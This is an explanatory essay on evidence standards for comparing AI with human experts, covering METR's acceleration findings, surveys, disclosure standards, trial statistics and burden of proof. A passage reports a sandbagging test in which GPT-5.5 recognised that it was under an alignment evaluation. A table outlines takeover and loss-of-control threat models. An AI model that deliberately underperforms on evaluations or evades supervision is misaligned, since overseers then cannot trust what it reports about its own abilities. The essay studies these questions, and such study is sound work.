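Both findings can be true, because speeding up part of a process leaves the rest to set the pace. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had already become the constraint at Anthropic, which called this a textbook case of Amdahl's law. In its general form the law is

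speed-up = 1 / (f₁/s₁ + f₂/s₂ + … + f_n/s_n)

where each f is the share of the original time that one kind of work took, and s is how many times faster that work now goes. Suppose AI makes the 26% of work it leads ten times as fast, makes another 65% 1.3 times as fast and leaves 9% unchanged. The whole then goes about 1.6 times as fast. If AI did its 26% instantly, the speed-up would still be only 1.7. These speeds are invented, but they show how Claude could lead a quarter of the work without doubling the pace.

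The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and a faster individual does not mean a faster company. By the same arithmetic, even if every answer were accurate, a twelvefold gain on 45% of the process, with no gain elsewhere, would speed up the whole by only 1.7 times.

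### What METR found inside the company

METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewing staff. It reported on 5 November that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, the yearly gain rose from about 15 points to 29. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI.

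METR's inside access made a difference. Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7 times in its card for Haiku 5.5, and METR's trend of 1.9 is higher mainly because it includes newer unreleased models. METR also saw a private version of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that research was significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR judged that it "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

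It is harder to say whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Zvi, thinks it appears to have. But AI may account for only part of a doubling in pace. If AI accounts for 80% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, it has multiplied the pace by 2^0.8, or about 1.7. At that share, the overall pace would have to reach about 2.4 times its old level for AI's contribution alone to be a doubling. That is above METR's central estimate but well inside its range, so the evidence is consistent with Anthropic having crossed the threshold or not.

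The trend is also less certain than the multiple of 1.9 suggests. Globaia notes that the multiple falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The lower figure would be more accurate if Anthropic had just been catching up after trailing its rivals in 2025. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. The data fit a one-off jump as well as they fit a loop in which each gain speeds up the next.

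Outsiders can't resolve much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He may be right, but the public still has to trust METR's account of the evidence. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though KSL notes that AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

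Anthropic had incentives to report both higher and lower figures. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may pay more for a company whose research is speeding up. But crossing a safety threshold brings costs and scrutiny. Readers therefore can't tell from the company's interest alone whether to adjust its figures up or down.

### Expert surveys and their definitions

Surveys reach people outside the companies. In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of experts from computer science, industry, economics and policy, alongside "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. It published the panel's latest forecast dates in June 2026 in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

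| | AI Impacts | Forecasting Research Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from | October 2023 | April–May 2026 |
| Definition | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | AI is better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Condition | Science continues without major disruption | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| Median date | 2047 | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |

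The surveys asked different questions, so their similar dates do not necessarily show agreement. AI Impacts included physical tasks such as plumbing, which should make its date later. The institute's dates assume that AGI arrives this century, and its median expert put the chance of that at 80%. If a typical expert held both views, the chance of AGI by 2050 would be 40% (half of 80%), so the date of even odds would be later than 2050.

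The wording of a survey question can shift forecasts by decades. AI Impacts asked some of its respondents when machines could carry out every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, and the median answer was 2116. When the question was about every *task*, the median was 2047. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the two dates should be close. Perhaps people think of a single chore when they read "task" and a whole career when they read "occupation". A summary that gives only one of the dates leaves out how much the forecast depends on the wording.

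Definitions don't explain every disagreement, though. In November 2026, the six forecasters of the AI Futures Project gave a 35% to 65% chance that, by the end of 2027, AI would be at least as good as the best human experts at almost every cognitive task, provided that nobody deliberately slowed down. This standard is at least roughly as demanding as the institute's definition, yet the two groups' dates are more than 20 years apart. The groups were selected differently, since people who join a project to forecast an intelligence explosion presumably took the idea seriously beforehand.

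Survey answers also go out of date. AI Impacts published another round of its survey in 2026, but respondents had answered in 2024, when the best model's time horizon was still under an hour.

### How the short-range forecasts turned out

Forecasts for 2050 can't be scored yet, but some shorter-term ones can. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts in the field gave it 8.6%. Two companies' models reached the gold-medal score in July 2025. One surprise proves little about a forecaster, since events with an 8.6% chance should happen about one time in 12. But the errors have repeatedly been underestimates, and the institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

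People who follow AI full-time have also underestimated its progress. According to Globaia, three months before METR's report, even the most bullish of the AI Futures Project's forecasters put the chance of progress as fast as METR found at less than 4%. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

Experts have tended to be too cautious about what models will score on benchmarks, so it is probably right to move their benchmark forecasts earlier. But the economists and machine learning experts who made predictions for METR's first developer trial expected AI to save a lot of time, and the work took longer with it. A forecast of when AI will outperform people in every occupation depends on both what models score and how much they help people at work, so moving that date earlier may not make it more accurate.

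## What would be adequate support for each position

How far outsiders can trust an AI company's comparison of its models with people depends on what the company discloses. Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) pointed out that the European Union's AI Act required developers to evaluate models that pose systemic risks, but no standards existed for the quality of those evaluations. Several groups have since proposed standards.

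### What developers should disclose

STREAM is a reporting standard for tests of whether models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, published it after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, AI companies and civil society. At most 23 of its 28 criteria apply to any one test, because some are alternatives. A developer that uses a human baseline has to disclose:

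- how many people took the test, their qualifications and how the developer recruited them
- their scores, the uncertainty in those scores, and any differences between their test and the model's
- how much time they had, what resources they could use and what reward they had for doing well

A developer without a human baseline has to explain why it has none and offer another comparison. McCaslin and colleagues warn that comparing models only with one another can make each new model look unremarkable beside the last, even as the models become more dangerous.

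Another criterion covers which results would have changed the developer's conclusion and whether the developer registered those conditions beforehand. In the standard's invented example, a company lists five conditions in advance and agrees to raise the model's risk level if the model meets three of them. One condition is that AI help improves novices' results by at least 30 percentage points.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These reports were among the most detailed of spring 2025 and were published before STREAM. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were partly met by at least one report. No report met the other seven, which included stating what would have falsified the conclusion.

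The Gemini report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how it compared with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, the model was ahead of the experts on three of six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

One of the added comparisons, on a virology test, is itself flawed because the experts had to select every correct answer, while the model had to pick only one. This difference can greatly affect the result. In OpenAI's report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the single-answer version, but on the harder select-all version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

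Reed, McCaslin and Righetti graded companies using STREAM, which they had helped write, though they invited the companies to dispute the grades. STREAM also covers only disclosure, so a company could get full marks for describing a bad test well.

*Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), from the research organisation RAND, covers the design, implementation, execution and documentation of tests. Its suggestions aim at reproducibility, external validity and internal validity, which is the degree to which a study's result has the cause the researchers claim. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes, treats expert capability assessments and human uplift studies as separate kinds of evaluation, so a developer shouldn't use a model's expert-level score in place of a trial with novices.

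### The medical precedent

Medical researchers faced similar problems when AI began to read scans. In 2019, Xiaoxuan Liu and colleagues reviewed 82 studies of deep learning in medical imaging. Only 14 tested the AI and health professionals on the same sample of images from outside the training data. In those studies, the AI detected 87.0% of the cases of disease and the professionals detected 86.4%.

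In 2020, Myura Nagendran and colleagues reviewed 81 non-randomised studies that compared AI with doctors. In 61 of them, the abstract claimed that AI was at least as good. But the median comparison group had only four experts, only nine studies followed new patients instead of using old records, and 58 had a high risk of bias.

*Trustworthy Augmented Intelligence in Health Care* describes the new reporting rules that followed, CONSORT-AI for reports of medical AI trials and SPIRIT-AI for the trial plans written beforehand. Under these rules, researchers should include details that ordinary trial rules leave out, such as the version of the algorithm and how doctors used its output.

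Later reviews suggest that publishing rules is not enough to make researchers follow them. *Detecting papilloedema as a marker of raised intracranial pressure using artificial intelligence* examined 27 studies of AI for detecting a swollen optic nerve. Most did not meet a checklist for AI in medical imaging, and only three had formally collected data on patients' ethnicity. However, the studies date from 2011 to 2024, so some came out before the checklist existed.

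The groups of clinicians compared with AI may have grown. *Externally validated and clinically useful machine learning algorithms to support patient-related decision-making* reviewed 56 cancer studies, most of which compared AI with clinicians. These comparisons used an average of 12 clinicians per model, but the number ranged from 1 to 109, so a few large groups could have raised the average while most were small.

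Medical journals can reject a paper that breaks the rules. *Trustworthy Augmented Intelligence in Health Care* says acceptance of the new rules depends on journals adopting them. AI developers publish their own reports, so if a company claims that its model outperforms experts but leaves out how many experts it tested, no editor can reject the claim.

Medicine also offers evidence that the most useful comparison may be between doctors with AI and doctors without it. The skin cancer review *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* cites a randomised trial in which AI help made clinicians' diagnoses more accurate. Generalists gained more than specialists. An AI that only matches specialists could therefore still do a lot of good in a clinic that has no specialist.

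### Guidelines for randomised trials

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adapts practices from medicine, psychology, economics and software engineering. Its 33 guidelines cover problems that drug trials rarely have. Researchers should keep the same version of the model throughout the trial, check whether the control group is secretly using AI, and give both groups the same interface apart from the AI. They should also state the result in a form that includes its limits. METR's first developer trial might read:

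Sixteen experienced open-source developers took an estimated 19% longer (95% interval 2% to 39%) to complete tasks on their own projects when they were allowed to use early-2025 AI tools than when they worked without AI. Claims about other developers, projects or tools need further evidence.

The guidelines also require a p-value below 0.005 for a new claim about what AI causes, while researchers usually require one below 0.05. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if AI had no effect. The interval in METR's trial implies a p-value of about 0.03, so the slowdown would meet the usual standard but not the stricter one.

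The stricter threshold requires larger trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, researchers need about 175 people in each group at a threshold of 0.05 and 296 at 0.005. The virology trial by Hong and colleagues had 153 people in total. Trials of nearly 600 people would be less likely to produce false positives, but there would be fewer of them, and recruitment might take longer while developers keep releasing new models. A threshold of 0.005 is reasonable for a general claim that AI makes programmers faster, but a government deciding whether to require a cheap safeguard this month may have to accept weaker evidence.

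Nobody has yet tested whether trials that follow the guidelines produce more reliable results.

### Superiority, non-inferiority and finding no difference

Under the guidelines, researchers should say in advance whether a trial is meant to show superiority, non-inferiority or equivalence. The same data can support one of these claims without supporting the others.

Suppose a model passes 84 of 100 tasks and people pass 80 of 100. The difference is 4 percentage points. If all the results are independent, its standard error is

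SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂) = √(0.84 × 0.16/100 + 0.80 × 0.20/100) ≈ 0.054

Here p₁ and p₂ are the pass rates of the model and the people, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of attempts. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the difference, from about −7 to +15 points.

Non-inferiority means that one side is not worse than the other by more than a margin fixed in advance. Equivalence means that neither side is better than the other by more than that margin.

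| Claim about the model | Where the interval has to lie | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Superior to people | Above 0 | Not shown |
| Non-inferior, 10-point margin | Above −10 | Shown |
| Non-inferior, 5-point margin | Above −5 | Not shown |
| Equivalent, 10-point margin | Between −10 and +10 | Not shown |

The 4-point lead is not established, so a headline saying "AI beats people" would be wrong. With the same pass rates, each side would need about 700 attempts for the interval to exclude zero. "No difference between AI and people" would also be wrong, because the data are compatible with a model that is 15 points better. Studies often fail to find a difference because they are small. For example, if both sides passed eight of ten tasks, the interval would run from about −35 to +35 points.

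The margin should depend on the consequences of being worse. A ten-point margin might be acceptable for a program that drafts product descriptions, but in cancer screening it could mean ten more missed tumours for every 100 patients who have one. Researchers also have to fix the confidence level in advance. A 90% interval for the same data starts at −4.9, so a company that switched to it after seeing the results could narrowly claim non-inferiority at the 5-point margin.

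The calculation changes if the model and the people attempt the same 100 tasks. The standard error then depends on the tasks where only one side passes:

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Here b is the number of tasks that only the model passes, c is the number that only people pass, and n is the total number of tasks. If b is 6 and c is 2, the model still leads by 4 points, but the interval narrows to about −1.5 to +9.5. This is now enough to show non-inferiority at the 5-point margin, but not superiority.

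Having few human participants has the opposite effect. Suppose only five people produced the 100 human results, each on a different 20 tasks. Some people are better than others, so 20 results from one person give less information about professionals in general than single results from 20 people. A common correction multiplies the variance (the squared standard error) of the human average by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

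where m is the number of results per person and ρ is the correlation between results from the same person. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.1, the variance is 2.9 times as large. The interval for the difference widens to about −11 to +19, and non-inferiority no longer holds even at the 10-point margin. The true interval should be wider still, because 1.96 is too small a multiplier when the human average rests on five people.

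In these examples, the same scores of 84 and 80 show non-inferiority at a margin of 5 points, only at 10 points, or at neither, depending on who did which tasks. Readers cannot tell these cases apart if a developer publishes only the two percentages.

### Claims that AI cannot do something

A developer that says a model is too weak to need stronger safeguards is claiming that the model can't do something. So is a skeptic who says that AI can't take over because it can't carry out a long plan. No number of failures can fully prove such a claim, though one genuine success can refute it.

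Suppose a model fails a task 30 times in 30 independent tries. The highest success rate p that remains compatible with this result at the 95% level solves

(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 9.5%. The data therefore can't rule out a model that succeeds about one time in ten. Such a model would have a 90% chance of at least one success in 22 tries. That would matter little if each failure alerted the police, but a great deal if a hacker could keep trying unnoticed.

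The attempts also have to be independent. If all 30 failed because a file was missing, they count as roughly one failure and provide almost no evidence about the model.

Extra tries don't help when the elicitation is weak, meaning that the evaluators haven't done enough to draw out what the model can do. Thirty failures under a poor harness put an upper bound on the model's success rate under that harness only. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) calls avoidable weakness of this kind a measurement failure. It cites a simulated cyberattack in which the UK AI Security Institute raised the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the small units of text a model processes. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget, so the score was only a lower bound on the model's ability.

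METR (2024) proposed that evaluators first make some basic attempts to improve a model's performance and then study the remaining failures. They should distinguish failures that more work on the set-up would probably fix from those it would not. For example, a model that can't open a file because of a faulty tool may succeed once the tool is repaired, but more set-up work may not help a model that repeatedly pursues a hopeless approach. METR based this advice on experience and had not tested it experimentally.

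A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI describes a test by the evaluation organisation Apollo in which GPT-5.5 had reason to think that high scores could block its release. It still answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised an alignment evaluation, compared with none in a version of the test without that incentive. The correct answers are good evidence against sandbagging in that test, but weaker evidence about how a model would behave if it had a stronger reason to hide an ability.

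To adequately support a claim that a model cannot do a task, evaluators should report the number of independent attempts, the highest success rate consistent with the results, and the model's budget and tools. They should also report whether performance was still rising when they stopped testing. A company could reasonably release a model for a few months based on such a claim, but it should repeat the tests when someone develops a better harness.

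### What each version of the arguments needs

The table shows what would support or undermine the capability premise in each version of the two larger arguments, and what would remain unknown even after a perfect comparison of AI with people.

| Version | Would support the capability premise | Would count against it | No human comparison can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research sets off an intelligence explosion (Good, *AI 2027*) | Agents match a leading company's research teams on projects lasting months, including the choice of what to study | With strong elicitation, agents keep choosing poor directions where human teams with the same time and resources succeed | Whether each round of improvement speeds up the next |
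| Superhuman AI defeats every organised defence (Yudkowsky and Soares) | Groups of agents beat well-equipped organisations at hacking, persuasion and long-term planning, even when the organisations look for weaknesses | Prepared human teams keep finding weaknesses that the agents and their developers can't fix | Whether AI would pursue power, and whether it could get the money, machines and access |
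| People lose control of AI that does not surpass them (Sienicki and Sienicki) | AI does consequential work faster than trained supervisors can check it | Supervisors reliably catch planted errors and sabotage at a realistic pace | How widely institutions will rely on AI, and whether they could still stop it |
| AI helps amateurs make weapons | Novices with AI complete far more of the difficult steps than novices with only the internet | A large trial with current models excludes any increase big enough to matter | Whether anyone would try, and whether they could get the materials |
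| AI solves humanity's problems by itself (the strong reading of Andreessen) | AI finds treatments that work in patients where research institutions with similar resources have failed | Human institutions keep making more confirmed discoveries with the same budget | Whether patients would get the treatments, and what else the AI would do |
| AI helps researchers get further (the modest reading of Andreessen) | Randomly chosen research groups with AI make more confirmed discoveries than groups without it | Large trials exclude any gain that would be worth the cost | Whether the benefits outweigh harms elsewhere |
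| A "country" of AI geniuses (Amodei) | One model beats leading experts in each listed field, and many copies together outperform large research organisations | Copies repeat one another's mistakes, so adding more stops helping well below the level of a human institution | Who would direct the work, and whether its results would help or harm people |

Each premise can also be about the near future. A claim such as "AI will soon match research teams" needs a dated forecast, a test that would settle it, and the track record of earlier forecasts made by the same method. Without a date, a believer can say after every failed test that AI will pass it later, and a skeptic can respond to every success by choosing a harder test.

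Some versions are much easier to test than others. Researchers can give AI to randomly chosen novices or research groups, with precautions where the work is dangerous. They can't let AI try to defeat every government, so supporters of that version must rely on substitutes such as simulated networks and war games. An AI that wins a war game has shown some of the skills that a takeover would need. Concluding that nobody could stop it requires further evidence about how closely the game resembles the world, including whether human defenders would have time to learn from an attack.

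The tests for amateurs and for professional researchers have the same basic design, but results for one group may not hold for the other. Experts may already know what an AI tells a novice, so AI could help novices a lot and experts hardly at all. Or an expert might benefit greatly from a half-correct answer that would mislead a novice. A trial showing that AI helps professional biologists would support the modest case for abundance but leave the risk from amateurs uncertain.

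The strongest version of techno-optimism must meet almost as demanding a standard of evidence as the claim that AI could defeat humanity. Exam results and contests with individual experts do not adequately support either position, and anyone who accepts them as support for one should accept them for the other.

### Burden of proof

Good evidence on these questions may take years to collect. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. The report makes no specific policy recommendations.

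The case for acting on weaker evidence starts from the cost of being wrong. Suppose a harm has probability p and would cost L, and a safeguard costs C and removes a share r of the risk. The safeguard is worth having if

p × r × L > C, or p > C / (r × L)

If the harm would cost $100 trillion and a $10 billion safeguard would remove a tenth of the risk, the safeguard is worth having whenever the probability of harm, p, is above 0.1%. A government would be foolish to wait until the harm was more likely than not. The case is stronger if the harm is irreversible, as extinction would be, because nobody could correct the mistake afterwards.

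The usual reply is that this reasoning can justify acting on any fear, because if L is large enough, even a tiny p justifies almost any sacrifice. Someone could demand a halt to AI research because AI might kill everyone, and someone else could demand faster research because AI might be the only way to stop a pandemic that would kill everyone. With an unlimited L on both sides, the formula supports both policies and gives no way to choose between them.

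This is a strong objection to treating L as unlimited or making up a value for p. It doesn't refute the idea that worse outcomes justify earlier action, which people accept when they buy fire insurance. But anyone who relies on that idea has to give some reason besides the severity of the outcome to think p is above the threshold. For AI, that means evidence for each step of the argument, including the capability premise. They also have to show that the safeguard would work. In the example above, a safeguard that removed only a thousandth of the risk would be justified only if p were above 10%, which is one way of stating the danger of acting too early.

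C has to include the benefits that a safeguard delays. If AI would save a million lives a year, a year's pause would lead to a million deaths, which are also irreversible. Caution therefore isn't always the safe choice. However, humanity could still develop the same cures a year later, while it couldn't recover from extinction. The number of deaths from a pause also depends on the capability premise, since less capable AI would save fewer lives.

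The amount of evidence required should therefore depend on the measure. Requiring developers to say how many experts they tested is a small burden, so suspicion that a model is dangerous is enough to justify it. A worldwide halt lasting years would need much stronger evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies adopted precautions against biological weapons in 2025. These were sensible without proof of danger because the companies could still release their models.

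The same reasoning can place the burden of proof on whoever wants to deploy a system. Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power write safety cases, which set out claims, evidence and the arguments linking them to show that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adapts this method to AI.

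A comparative safety case argues that an AI system is no worse than what it would replace. This is useful when nobody knows the right answer. Lee and colleagues discuss an AI system that evaluates tenders for a government. There may be no agreed "best" bid, but researchers can compare the system's choices with those of experienced officials. A non-inferiority test with a fixed margin would then give the claim that the system is "no worse" a precise meaning.

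The weakness is that the human baseline may be unsafe. Lee and colleagues note that AI systems are often compared with people or older software that nobody formally certified. If officials regularly favour familiar companies, an AI that does so equally often is "no worse" but still unfair. Repeated comparisons can also let standards slip. If each new version may be up to five points worse than the last, the fourth replacement could be 20 points worse than the officials. The developer should therefore compare each new version with the original human baseline.

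AIs and humans with the same average error rate can pose different risks. Suppose 100 offices each have an official who overlooks a different kind of fraud. A criminal who learns one official's weakness can exploit one office. If all 100 offices install the same AI, which overlooks no more fraud than the average official, a criminal who learns its weakness can exploit all of them. A comparative safety case has to cover such shared failures, which evaluators can't detect from one office's score.
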